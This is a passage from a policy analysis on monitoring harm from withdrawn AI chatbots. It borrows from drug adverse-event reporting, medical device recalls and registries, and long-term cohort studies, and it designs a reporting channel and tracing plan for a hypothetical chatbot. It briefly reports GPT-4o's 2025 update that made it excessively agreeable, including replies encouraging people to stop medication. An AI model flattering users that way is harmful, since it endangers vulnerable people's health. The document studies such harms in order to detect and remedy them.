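The best-known public collections of AI harms mainly record events in the news. Two proposals come closer to pharmacovigilance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended a government system for reporting adverse events. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by one particular system report their experiences and the reports are analysed together.

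| Scheme | What it collects | Can it record harm from a discontinued version? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that people submit, typically news events | Yes, but the version is likely to be missing unless the story named it |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | AI-related headlines from around the world | Only if the harm makes the news |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Entries from the AI Incident Database, with extra labels | Only if the original entry does |
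| California proposal | Reports from developers and users | Depends on how lawmakers define events and reporters |
| Aggregated individual reporting | Reports from people affected by one system | Yes, if its administrator tracks versions and keeps it open |

The existing collections help identify what kinds of things go wrong, but they cannot produce a meaningful reporting ratio for a model. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the police's conduct, and the entry is little help in estimating how often the software fails. A thousand former users who became ill one at a time would be unlikely to make the news.

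Schemes for reporting flaws, including bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, have a different weakness because they usually aim to fix one reported problem at a time. After a shutdown there is no product to fix, so a company could close the scheme and think it had lost nothing.

#### The California proposal

Bommasani and colleagues list four choices that designers of a reporting system must make: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results. Mandatory reporting usually applies to businesses, while the public may report voluntarily. SB 53, which California passed later in 2025, requires reports only of the most serious incidents, so the broader system remains a proposal.

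Each choice could affect whether retired systems are covered. If only companies that currently offer a model have to report, a company's duty to report ends when it shuts the model down. If the report form has no field for the version, analysts cannot separate reports about GPT-4o from reports about the model that replaced it under the same product name. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss thresholds based on the number of users. A threshold that counted current users would exclude every retired system, so lawmakers would need to count everyone who had ever used the system.

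#### Aggregated individual reporting

In the mechanism Dai and colleagues define, people report specific experiences with a named system, the administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. They contrast VAERS, where analysts look for reactions that occur unusually often, with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned for a reply. A chatbot provider that followed the bureau's approach could answer every complaint and still miss a pattern across them.

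Social media posts served as informal reports of harm after OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. Users shared examples online, including replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medicine, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with spiritual delusions that had built up over weeks of conversation, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a crude tally of complaints, and that Reddit's long personal stories did not. They acknowledge that the second problem was also harder to solve.

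Social media would be even less useful for detecting harm after a withdrawal, because people mostly complain publicly about products they still use. However, in another study, Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Investigators could have used those posts to spot a new kind of use early, but not to learn how common it was or whether it harmed anyone.

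The proposal needs two changes for retired systems. Dai and colleagues suggest putting a reporting button inside the product, but the button disappears at shutdown, so former users need another way to report harm. Their main example of a developer's response is returning to an earlier version. After a withdrawal, the useful responses are warning other former users, offering them help and testing whether the successor has the same fault.

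Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Reports may be biased, some people may try to manipulate them, and many of those affected may never hear of the scheme. Funding is also a problem. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues cite as an outside audit of an algorithm, no longer exists. A reporting channel that has to stay open for years after a product is withdrawn is especially vulnerable to funding problems.

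### Where the drug analogy fails

A drug has a fixed composition. EMA relies on this when it asks companies to handle all suspected reactions to an active substance, whatever the product's brand name, strength or form. People who took the same substance under different names share an exposure that matters for safety.

One AI product name can cover several models, as with OpenAI's "chat-latest", and one model can run inside many products with different instructions and filters. Analysts should therefore record both the product and the model and compare the reports grouped each way, because using only one grouping would mix different models under one name or combine products as unlike as a companion chatbot and a tax assistant. If reports of self-harm are unusually common for one companion app but not for other products using the same model, the app's design is a likelier cause than the model,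 though its users may also differ.

Biological medicines, such as vaccines, are a closer match to AI systems than ordinary pills are. They come from living cells and can vary between batches, so the EU wants reports to identify the brand and batch number. The equivalent for a chatbot is its version, which the provider can look up in its records if the user gives a date.

Dose is harder to carry over from drugs to chatbots. Twenty milligrams of a drug is the same for everyone who takes it, but two people who each spend 20 hours with a chatbot have different conversations, partly because of what they wrote. Hours of use are still worth recording, since harm that rises steadily with use would be some evidence that the chatbot caused it. But heavy use can also be a symptom of the illness being attributed to the chatbot.

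A drug also has a limited set of approved uses, so analysts know roughly who takes it, but people use general-purpose models for anything from finding recipes to coping with grief. If the retired model was popular with lonely people and the other models with programmers, a larger share of its reports would probably be about depression even if it harmed nobody. The fairest comparison is with reports from people who used other models for the same purpose.

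The pharmacovigilance model applies best to the start of the process. A reporting system for AI can also accept suspicions from anyone, set a low bar for a valid report and review the cases together. The statistics transfer less well, and a reporting ratio for an AI model should only determine which reports someone reads first.

### The channel for the invented chatbot

The independent custodian that holds the chatbot's archive should also run the reporting channel. Dai and colleagues point out that a developer knows most about its own updates but may ignore the results, while an outsider is less likely to ignore them but knows less about the updates. A custodian with the provider's version history would have the information without the conflict of interest. In the United States, NASA similarly collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator.

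The form should be short, with only the first four items compulsory.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Reporter's contact details | Follow-up questions and finding duplicates |
| Affected person's age, and account email if known | Showing whether the person was a minor, and looking up versions |
| What happened and when it began | Telling delayed harm from end-of-use harm |
| Name of the chatbot | Linking the report to the product (the version is not required) |
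| Dates, rough hours and purpose of use | A substitute for dose and for the condition a drug treats |
| Other chatbots, illnesses, medicines or major events | Other possible causes |
| What prompted the report now | Separating reports that followed news, a lawyer's letter or an invitation |
| Permission to look up the person's records | Access to conversations, if they still exist |

The form's first screen should give a crisis line's number, because some people will write while they are in danger. Parents, doctors and teachers should be able to report, by telephone as well as online. The provider should put the form's address on the app's last screen and in its final email to users, and link to it from a page at the chatbot's old web address. It should also send the address to crisis services and doctors' associations, whose members may see former users without knowing the reporting channel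 exists.

Suppose a mother suspects that a withdrawn chatbot contributed to her son's eating disorder. Her report is valid once it includes her contact details, his age, the illness and the chatbot's name. If she adds the email address of his account, the custodian can find out which versions he used, provided his choices about his records allow it. A trained reader classes the illness as serious, and within 15 days the custodian sends an anonymised copy of the report to the company that supplied the underlying model. That company may have to report it as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The custodian then looks for similar cases.

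The custodian should keep unprompted reports separate from those it collects through its yearly contact with former users. If it mixed them, a year with a large survey could look like a year with more harm. EMA makes the same distinction for drugs, and classes reports that a company gathers through an organised programme as solicited. EMA now also expects a company that systematically monitors social media to document the purpose of the monitoring, its sources and how the company handles any reactions it finds. The custodian could monitor the forums where the chatbot's former users meet, and document the same things.

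Even a well-run channel would receive reports from only a minority of the people harmed. If one in 20 of the 1,000 people whom the chatbot seriously harmed reported it, the custodian would receive 50 reports, about five of them concerning people who were minors at the time. Its staff could read every report, but they could not calculate a reporting ratio, which requires reports on other chatbots in the same format. A regulator would have to set up a shared database for that. Until one exists, the custodian should at least publish its form and its totals so that others can copy the form and add to the totals.

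The channel should stay open for at least the five years of yearly contact, and then until an authority agrees to close it. The custodian should keep the reports for ten years after the shutdown, as drug companies must after an authorisation ends. The youngest users would then be 23, and a doctor who saw one of them for depression could still find out whether other users had reported it.

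## Finding the people affected and the copies still in use: the device recall and registry model

A reporting channel works only if people come forward, and most people harmed by a product never report it. A medical implant stays in the body after sales stop and may fail years later, so its maker can't rely on reports alone. Somebody has to find the patients and warn them, which requires names and addresses. AI providers need to find both the people who used a discontinued system and the copies of it that others are still running.

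### How tracking and registries work

In the United States, the FDA can order a manufacturer to track certain devices to the patient, including some implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year, under Part 821 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. When a surgeon implants a tracked device, the hospital sends the manufacturer the patient's name and address along with the device's serial or lot number. If the FDA asks, the manufacturer normally has ten working days to say who has which device. Patients may refuse to share their details. A manufacturer that stops selling the device must keep tracking it, and one that goes out of business must give its tracking records to the FDA.

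Devices have a unique device identifier, a code on the label with two parts. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other gives details such as the lot, serial number and expiry date. A hospital that scans the code into the patient's record can later find the patients with devices from a faulty batch without contacting everyone else.

An implant registry also records what happens after the operation. If a surgeon later has to replace an artificial hip, the registry links this second operation, called a revision, to the first. Researchers can work out from these links what share of each model has needed replacing. The National Joint Registry, which began in England and Wales, has recorded more than 4.5 million procedures since April 2003, according to HQIP (2025), the British organisation that hosts it.

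### Björk-Shiley heart valves

Shiley, a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer, began selling the Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave heart valve in the late 1970s. A metal strut held the valve's disc in place. If the strut broke, blood flowed through the heart uncontrolled and the patient could die within minutes or hours. Shiley stopped making the valve in 1986 and recalled the unused ones. It could not sensibly recall the valves already inside people, because for most patients replacing the valve was more dangerous than leaving it in.

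These patients needed a warning so that they would recognise the symptoms and get to a heart surgeon quickly. For years Shiley wrote only to doctors. It agreed to contact patients in August 1990, after the FDA said it might order the company to. The Los Angeles Times article *Shiley Heart-Valve Recipients Are Focus of Worldwide Search* (1991) describes the search for 55,000 people that followed. Some of them had received their valves 14 years earlier. Shiley had supplied a card for hospitals to fill in at each operation, but hospitals returned fewer than half of the cards, and the returned cards gave patients' names without addresses or telephone numbers.

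Shiley hired Medic Alert, a non-profit organisation known for its medical bracelets, partly because it expected doctors to cooperate more readily with a charity than with the manufacturer. Medic Alert asked 19,000 heart specialists and 475 North American hospitals for help. The Los Angeles Times reported that by January 1991 about 200 of the hospitals had agreed and 15 had refused, but many hospital records had old addresses. About 23,000 recipients probably lived in North America, and five weeks after the public announcement Medic Alert had registered 1,500 people.

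*Search on for users of faulty heart valves* (Taylor, 1990) reports that about 1,400 of the 1,500 to 2,000 Canadian recipients, or 70% to 93%, had registered with Medic Alert before the search had properly started. Many Canadian hospitals encouraged patients to register.

Keeping a list of patients was cheap compared with rebuilding one. Medic Alert charged Shiley $25 to register each patient and $10 a year to keep the record up to date. At those prices, registering all 23,000 North American recipients would have cost $575,000, but Shiley had committed $2 million to the first year or so. Much of the difference presumably paid for finding people.

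The search started late but was still worthwhile. When it began, the FDA had received reports of 313 fractures and 204 deaths. *Twenty-five-year experience with the Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valve* (Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2005) reports 633 fractures by December 2003, or 0.7% of the 86,000 valves implanted. *The Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave Heart Valve Experience* (Harrison, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2013) reports 663 failures by 2012. More than half of the reported failures therefore came to light over four years after Shiley stopped making the valve, although some of the late reports may have concerned earlier fractures.

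#### What the list made possible

In 1992 a Dutch study showed that some of the larger valves were breaking about four times as often as researchers had thought. The risk of fracture was roughly 1% a year for one group that Shiley had welded between February 1981 and June 1982. FDA's *Important Information on Shiley C-C Valve Fractures* (1992) estimates that 2,200 Americans had these valves, about a tenth of US recipients, and tells doctors they can identify the valves by serial number.

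This changed the medical advice for that tenth. According to Pfizer's spokesman, about 5% of patients died in open-heart surgery. At the average fracture rate of 7 in 10,000 a year, a patient's chance of a fracture over ten years was about 0.7%, so surgery made no sense. At 1% a year, the chance was about 10%, and since two-thirds of fractures were fatal, the risk of dying from one was about 7%. That made replacing the valve a reasonable choice, especially for younger patients. The FDA required Shiley to tell patients, through Medic Alert, whether the new figures applied to them, and the other nine-tenths learned that their risk had not changed.

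#### What patients and researchers lost without records

The valve's serial number remained important for decades because it helped a court-appointed panel decide which patients qualified for a replacement paid for by Pfizer's settlement fund. Under the guidelines of the Bowling v. Pfizer Supervisory Panel (2003), the claims administrator used the serial number to look up the valve's size, its date of manufacture, who had welded it and how many others from the same batch had broken. The calculation started from a risk of 0.094% a year for a 35-year-old with a standard 60-degree valve, then multiplied it by a factor for each feature that raised or lowered the risk. A patient whose serial number was unknown qualified only if she was under 35 and had a large valve implanted in a particular position before April 1984, or if an X-ray clearly showed that the strut had already partly broken. A 50-year-old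 with an equally dangerous valve but an unknown serial number would not have qualified without such an X-ray.

Researchers also had trouble working out how dangerous the valve was. To calculate a failure rate, they had to divide the number of fractures by the number of people still living with the valve. According to *Utilization of manufacturers' implant card data to estimate heart valve failure* (Grunkemeier, Chandler and colleagues, 1993), manufacturers did not actively track patients, so the number still living had to be estimated from an assumed death rate. Assuming too few deaths from other causes would overstate that number and make the valve look safer than it was.

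The number of fractures was uncertain too, because a death from a broken valve can look like a heart attack. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in a letter to the FDA, *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994), that the true number was probably at least 1,500, against 386 reported. This was a campaigner's estimate, but it had some support. Dutch doctors had removed 24 valves from patients who showed no sign of a fault, and found that one leg of the strut had already broken in seven. The Netherlands had a database of its valve patients, and the doctors thought this might have encouraged surgeons there to remove valves before they failed.

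The panel funded research on detecting cracked struts by the sound of the valve and by imaging, but Harrison and colleagues report that no method was suitable for checking large numbers of patients, so none could replace the list.

### Metal-on-metal hips

With artificial hips, the problem was visible in the records early, but the people who could have used them were slow to act. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its ASR hip in 2003. Both parts of the joint were metal, and as they rubbed together they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue.

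*Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) describes the events leading to the recall of DePuy's ASR hip. Australia's joint registry reported a high revision rate in 2007 and again in 2008, and DePuy withdrew the hip there at the end of 2009. That year, the registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced 7.5% of ASR resurfacing hips within three years, more than twice the British benchmark of about 1% a year. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted almost 100,000.

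The evidence was persuasive because it compared the ASR with other products. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports Australian data in which 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed revision within five years, against 4% of other resurfacing hips. A surgeon who had done ten of these operations and seen one fail could easily have blamed bad luck.

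The global recall still came three years after the first Australian report. DePuy first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. The registry for England and Wales did not report the ASR to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), until April 2010, and surgeons went on implanting it that year. Wienroth and colleagues blame the whole governance system, and they note that industry held 23% of the seats on the registry's steering committee. A registry for AI systems would need a rule, set in advance, for who must act and by what date when a product does much worse than comparable ones.

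Most patients kept their hips after the recall, so they still needed monitoring. *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* reports that about 1.5 million large metal-on-metal hips, of all brands, had been implanted worldwide and at least 80% were still in place. The MHRA first advised yearly checks for five years. In February 2012 it extended them to the life of the device for patients with the larger sizes (Gaffney, 2012, *MHRA: Patients With Metal-on-Metal Hips Need Extensive Monitoring*).

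The MHRA's *All metal-on-metal (MoM) hip replacements* (2017) advises yearly checks for everyone with an ASR resurfacing hip while the implant is in place. Patients answer a questionnaire about pain and movement and have a blood test for cobalt and chromium. If their questionnaire score worsens or their metal levels rise, they should have a scan. The MHRA advises checking people who feel well because tissue can die around the joint before they notice anything. For some men with large, better-proven hip implants and no symptoms, it advises a check in the first year, another at seven years and then one every three years.

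*How much does a Medical and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency medical device alert for metal-on-metal hip arthroplasty patients really cost?* argues that the clinical evidence for intensive checks on these patients is questionable and that finding a small number of hidden cases is unlikely to justify the expense. Checks on former users of a retired AI system could have the same problem, which is one reason to contact a sample of them each year rather than all of them.

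### People who never had an account

Finding an AI system's account holders is easier than finding heart patients was in 1990. A chatbot's provider usually has an email address for everyone who signed up and the dates they used it. These records are a starting point, though some people will have shared an account or lied about their age.

People whom a system scored are much harder to find. A job applicant or benefits claimant may never learn that software ranked her, and the company that sold the software may never have had her name. Only the deployer knows who she is, so the deployer has to keep the list. For each person, it should record the date, the score, the version of the system and the decision that followed. Under the EU AI Act, deployers of many high-risk systems will have to tell people that they are using such a system to make decisions about them, but this notice doesn't create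 a list for finding those people later. Logs can't be used to find them either if the deployer deletes them after the Act's six-month minimum.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority had to work out afterwards whom it had harmed. From 2013 to 2019, it used a risk model that counted dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Frimpong cites Amnesty International's report that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances.

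The parliamentary inquiry's figure of 26,000 families turned out to be too low. The government set up a recovery organisation, and parents who thought they were victims had to apply. More than 60,000 had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the organisation had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. Each recognised parent was entitled to at least €30,000, but people with larger losses often had to wait years for the rest, and many were still waiting in 2025.

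The tax authority had a file on each of these families but still left them to come forward. As a result, parents who had moved abroad or no longer opened official letters could easily have missed the deadline, and staff had to examine tens of thousands of applications from people who turned out not to qualify. A list of scores would not have settled every case, because the model only selected applications for closer checks, and the damage came from what officials did next, such as demanding back tens of thousands of euros. But if the list had also recorded each decision, the authority could have written first to the families whom the model had flagged and officials had then ordered to repay.

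Such a list is itself dangerous because it names people whom a faulty system flagged as suspicious. The deployer should store it apart from the working files so that officials don't later mistake it for evidence.

### Copies that are still running

A provider that has found its users may still have to deal with copies of the system. How much it can do depends on where the copies are.

| Copy | Who can list it | What the provider can do |
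|---|---|---|
| Product that another business built on the model | The provider, from its billing records | Cut off access and have the business warn its own users |
| Version tuned on a customer's data but kept on the provider's servers | The provider | Shut it down, after saving a copy for investigators |
| Model trained on the old model's answers | Whoever trained it | Publish a warning and a test for the fault |
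| Downloaded weights | Nobody, completely | Take down the official copy, warn known downloaders and offer a safer replacement |

Business customers are in much the same position as hospitals in a device recall. OpenAI can see which companies pay for GPT-4o, but it may not know who uses their products, so any warning has to go through those companies. When a doctor gave Medic Alert the names of valve patients, it sent the doctor information to pass on, then wrote directly to any patient the doctor had not contacted within 35 days. AI providers could put a similar rule in their contracts.

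A model can also pass on its behaviour through its answers, because developers often train new models on text from existing ones. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on about 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the examples are still on the internet and anyone can train another model on them. A model trained on a retired chatbot's conversations might pick up the chatbot's habit of agreeing with everything, and the only way to know is to test it.

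#### Why nobody can recall released weights

Model weights are ordinary files, so anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, rename them and run them on a computer with no internet connection, without the provider knowing. A heart valve, by contrast, can be traced through its serial number and the surgeon who implanted it. The provider can revoke the licence to use the weights, but it can only enforce this against people it can find.

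Withdrawn models and datasets stay in use. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Other users uploaded copies, so people could keep using the model much as before. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, but copies and edited versions remained in circulation, and researchers continued to train face-recognition systems on them.

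The websites that host models can't recall weights either, but they can slow their spread and help with warnings:

- They can remove the files but leave the page up with an explanation. If they delete the whole page, somebody who looks up the model later will find a stranger's copy and no warning.
- If downloaders had to sign in, the host can email them.
- Many uploaders state which model theirs is based on, so the host can list the descendants and put a notice on each page.
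- A host can compute a digital fingerprint of the withdrawn file and block identical uploads. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so this catches only exact copies.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people are exposed to a model, because a company may serve a million customers from a single download, and an enthusiast may download a model ten times without ever using it.

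This makes the decision to release more important than anything the provider can do later. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to have ways to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. It also lists staged release, in which access widens step by step, among the controls that reduce risk. Developers can't deactivate a model once they have published its weights, so a developer that plans to publish them should first run the model on its own servers long enough for serious faults to have a chance to appear.

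### Tracing the invented chatbot's users and copies

The provider of the hypothetical chatbot has to find a million former regular users, and perhaps some copies still in use. Most of this work is easier while the app is still running.

| When | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Before announcing the closure | Save a contact list with each user's email address, stated age, and the versions, dates and hours of use | Provider |
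| While the app still runs | Ask users to confirm an address that will work for the next five years | Provider |
| Last day | Show a closing notice in the app and email it to everyone | Provider |
| First month | Try another route, such as a text message, if an email bounces | Custodian |
| First month | List all tuned versions and partner companies' apps, and get written confirmation of which are off | Provider and model supplier |
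| Day 35 | Write directly to users of any partner app whose owner has not yet warned them | Custodian |
| Every three months for a year | Search model hosts and dataset sites for stray copies | Custodian |
| Every year for five years | Update the contact list | Custodian |

Confirming addresses matters most for the 100,000 minors. Many will have signed up with a school account that stops working when they leave, and few 14-year-olds still use the same email address at 19. The app should ask for a personal address and, for younger users, a parent's as well.

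The custodian should take over the contact list at closure. Medic Alert refused to give patients' names to Shiley, the FDA or lawyers suing over the valve, but the FDA still held Shiley responsible for any failures in the search. The same arrangement would suit the chatbot, since former users might not want to hear from the provider, or might reasonably fear that it would use their answers against them in court.

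Users who ask for erasure come off the list, so the closing notice has to reach them before they ask. It should explain that the custodian can't warn people whose addresses it no longer has.

#### What the notice should say

The closing notice goes to everyone, most of whom have not been harmed. It should say when the service ends, how to get a copy of past conversations, where to get help and where to report a problem. It should also say that some people find losing a companion chatbot hard. It need not list everything the chatbot might have done. The subject line should not reveal what kind of service it was, because other people may see it. A teenager, for example, may not want her family to learn that she had an AI boyfriend.

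Medic Alert tested its approach on patients in focus groups, then wrote a three-page warning letter that did not mention the possibility of death until the second page. This may have frightened fewer people, but anyone who stopped reading after the first page missed the main point. The FDA thought the mailing to doctors looked like slick advertising for a new product, and Medic Alert had to add large red lettering to the envelopes.

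Frightening people does harm. If the custodian told a million people that the chatbot may have damaged their mental health, some would start to blame it for ordinary unhappiness, and the custodian would receive many reports that nobody could interpret. Some people might also stop trusting the therapist or crisis line they had found through it. But there is some reason to think that people can cope with bad news if they are also told the odds and what they can do. Keith Hollingsworth, a 79-year-old retired farmer with a Shiley heart valve, was disturbed by newspaper stories about fractures and called the company. After he learned the odds, he said he wasn't scared, and he worked out how to reach the nearest heart surgeon, about an hour and a half away. This is a single case, and Hollingsworth had chosen to call the company.

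The better way to limit alarm is to warn fewer people, as the FDA did with the valves. Suppose the custodian discovers two years after the closure that one version, which ran for three months, often encouraged users to eat less. Usage records show that 150,000 people talked to that version. The custodian should write to them, say plainly on the first page what it found and how common it was, and suggest a doctor or an eating-disorder helpline. If the story has reached the news, it should also write to the other 850,000 users and tell them they never used that version.

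#### What counts as a good response

The closing notice should be measured by how many people received it rather than how many replied. In the last month, the notice can be shown to everyone who opens the app, with a record of each showing, and email can reach most of the rest. Reaching 90 per cent would be a reasonable target, but it would leave out 100,000 people, about 100 of them seriously harmed if they were typical.

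The provider should ask each minor, or a parent, to confirm an address, rather than only checking that the notice was delivered. The response from the Canadian valve patients suggests that 70% is possible when somebody asks at the right time, although a heart patient has a stronger motive to register than a teenager whose app is closing. At 70%, the custodian could still reach about 70 of the 100 minors whom the chatbot seriously harmed. If the provider waited a year and then sent a single email, one in ten might be a good result.

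Harmed users may be harder to reach than others, which those figures don't account for. Someone who became ill may have deleted the app or stopped reading email. The custodian can partly check this without contacting anyone, because the usage records include everyone who did not ask for erasure. If most people who confirmed an address were adults who chatted for an hour a week, and most who did not were 15-year-olds who talked to the app until three in the morning, the custodian should spend the rest of its tracing budget on the 15-year-olds, even if the overall confirmation rate is high.

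## Following former users for years: the cohort model

To find out whether the chatbot made any former users ill, researchers need to follow a cohort of them alongside a comparison group, because some would have become ill without using the chatbot. A warning letter informs former users but doesn't provide this evidence.

The custodian of a cohort questions everyone who joined, so it can calculate a rate of harm. Reports can't supply one because most cases go unreported. If 800 of 10,000 former users of the invented chatbot are depressed after two years, the rate is 8%, and the custodian can compare it with the rate among similar people who never used the chatbot. Asking repeatedly also establishes the order of events, which matters because the chatbot can't have caused a depression that began before the user first used it, though it may have made it worse.

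### DES

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015) cites an estimate of two to four million users. Trials in the early 1950s found that the drug didn't work, but doctors kept prescribing it. The babies looked normal at birth.

In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston treated eight young women for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that was rare even in old women. Herbst and his colleagues, working with the patients' mothers, looked for something the eight had in common. They ran a case-control study, which starts from people who are already ill and compares their past with that of similar people who are not. Hoover (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In-Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, gives the result:

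| | Mother took DES | Mother did not |
|---|---|---|
| 8 patients | 7 | 1 |
| 32 controls | 0 | 32 |

A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The study appeared in 1971, and later that year the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

The case-control design was efficient. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed this cancer, so researchers following exposed daughters from birth would have needed about 7,000 to see seven cases. But a case-control study can only examine an illness that somebody has already noticed, and it doesn't measure how many exposed people fall ill.

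#### What the cohorts found

Researchers began following DES daughters in the mid-1970s. The largest group came from five medical centres whose records showed which mothers had taken the drug. Another consisted of the daughters of women in a 1950s trial at the University of Chicago. After Congress ordered continued follow-up in 1992, the US National Cancer Institute merged these groups with a third and sent out questionnaires in 1994, 1997 and 2001.

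Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011) published the combined results in a paper with the same title as Hoover's talk. They had data on 4,653 exposed and 1,927 unexposed women. Those who answered the later questionnaires were 48 on average at the last contact. The table gives the estimated share of women affected by age 45, or by 55 for the cancers and cervical changes. The pregnancy and birth figures cover only women who had been pregnant or given birth. The neonatal death figures are rounded ones from the National Cancer Institute.

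| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Premature delivery | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Early miscarriage | 50.3% | 38.6% |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) | 26.4% | 13.7% |
| Miscarriage in the second trimester | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Stillbirth | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Death of a newborn | 8% | 1% |
| Precancerous changes of the cervix | 6.9% | 3.4% |
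| Early menopause | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The cancer that revealed the drug's danger was the rarest of the listed harms. Among 1,000 exposed daughters, about one developed it, while about 178 more were infertile than expected without the drug. An individual doctor would have had little reason to connect a patient's infertility with a pill her mother took, since 15.5% of unexposed women were infertile too.

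The women who took DES often had a history of miscarriage, so their daughters might have inherited the same problems. The Chicago trial helps to answer this objection. Its doctors assigned women alternately to DES or a placebo, and the daughters' results were similar to those in the other groups for every outcome except ectopic pregnancy, where the Chicago daughters fared worse. Daughters with unusual tissue in the vagina, a sign of early and heavy exposure, also had higher risks for most outcomes, which is consistent with DES being the cause.

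Longer follow-up also weakened one finding. The 2011 paper found an increase in breast cancer risk that was only just distinguishable from chance, and the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* reports that the increase was smaller in a 2019 update. A European study found no difference in risk.

#### Grandchildren and lost records

Since 2000 the institute has also followed the daughters' daughters. Titus, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, compared 964 granddaughters of women who took DES with 529 others and found little evidence of extra cancer (18 cases against 13). Most were under 30 when they joined, so it is too early to rule out cancers of middle age. There are weaker hints of other effects, including irregular periods. *Effects of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals in the Brain*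 cites a study of American nurses in which 7.7% of the grandchildren of women who took DES had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, compared with 5.2% of other children.

Titus and colleagues had to reach the granddaughters through their mothers, who gave contact details for only about half of those old enough to join. Parents could reduce enrolment in a study of a chatbot's younger users in the same way.

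Researchers can still find people after decades if somebody recorded their names at the time. In 1992, researchers located all but 8% of the original groups of women who had taken DES themselves, according to *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy*. Some of these women had been pregnant 40 years earlier, though researchers had contacted many of them in between. For people outside the cohorts, the National Cancer Institute warns that confirming exposure may be impossible in most cases because the medical records are gone. The study doesn't accept new participants, so the people who set up the original lists decided who could be included.

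### Pituitary growth hormone

From 1963 to 1985, a US government programme supplied growth hormone, extracted from the pituitary glands of dead people, to about 7,700 children who were not growing normally. In 1985 officials learned that three young men treated with the hormone had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare, fatal brain disease that can spread through misfolded proteins called prions. They stopped distribution immediately and began to follow the recipients.

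*National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)*, from NIDDK, the US institute that deals with hormone diseases, reports 36 cases to date. Symptoms began between 14 and 51 years after the start of treatment. The count was 26 by 2004, so the other ten people died or fell ill after that, about two decades or more after the programme closed.

The 36th case, a woman who began treatment at seven in 1971, had her first symptoms at 58. Because she took the hormone for more than nine years, Ribeiro, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Cadaveric Human Growth Hormone–Associated Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease with Long Latency Period, United States*, calculated her latency from more than one starting date. It was 51.3 years from her first dose and 42.1 from her last. Their best estimate is 48.3 years, counted from the middle of her treatment before 1978, the period when the hormone was most likely to be contaminated.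 Anyone who measures latency for a chatbot will also have to choose a starting date, because a person who used it for two years has no single date of exposure.

To protect patients' privacy, the programme did not collect their names until 1985. Officials then asked doctors for the names and obtained 6,272. They never identified about 1,400 other patients, five of whom developed CJD. Many doctors had not recorded which batch each child received, so researchers couldn't trace the contamination to particular batches. But they found that nobody who started on the programme's hormone after 1977, when a laboratory introduced a new purification step, has developed the disease. Knowing when a product changed can therefore be useful even when individual records are poor.

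#### Deaths nobody was looking for

The follow-up also found that adrenal crisis had killed more patients than CJD. Some children who lack growth hormone also lack the hormone that controls the adrenal glands, and without treatment an ordinary illness can cause a fatal collapse. NICHD's *Study of Growth Hormone Treatment & Creutzfeldt-Jacob Disease* reports 59 deaths from adrenal crisis, against 26 from CJD at that time. The growth hormone did not cause these deaths, but a cheap drug can prevent such deaths, and the institutes warned patients about the danger. Researchers who had recorded only CJD would have missed this danger. The custodian of the chatbot's cohort should likewise record every death and serious illness, even if the original question was about self-harm.

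#### Did some recipients also get Alzheimer's disease?

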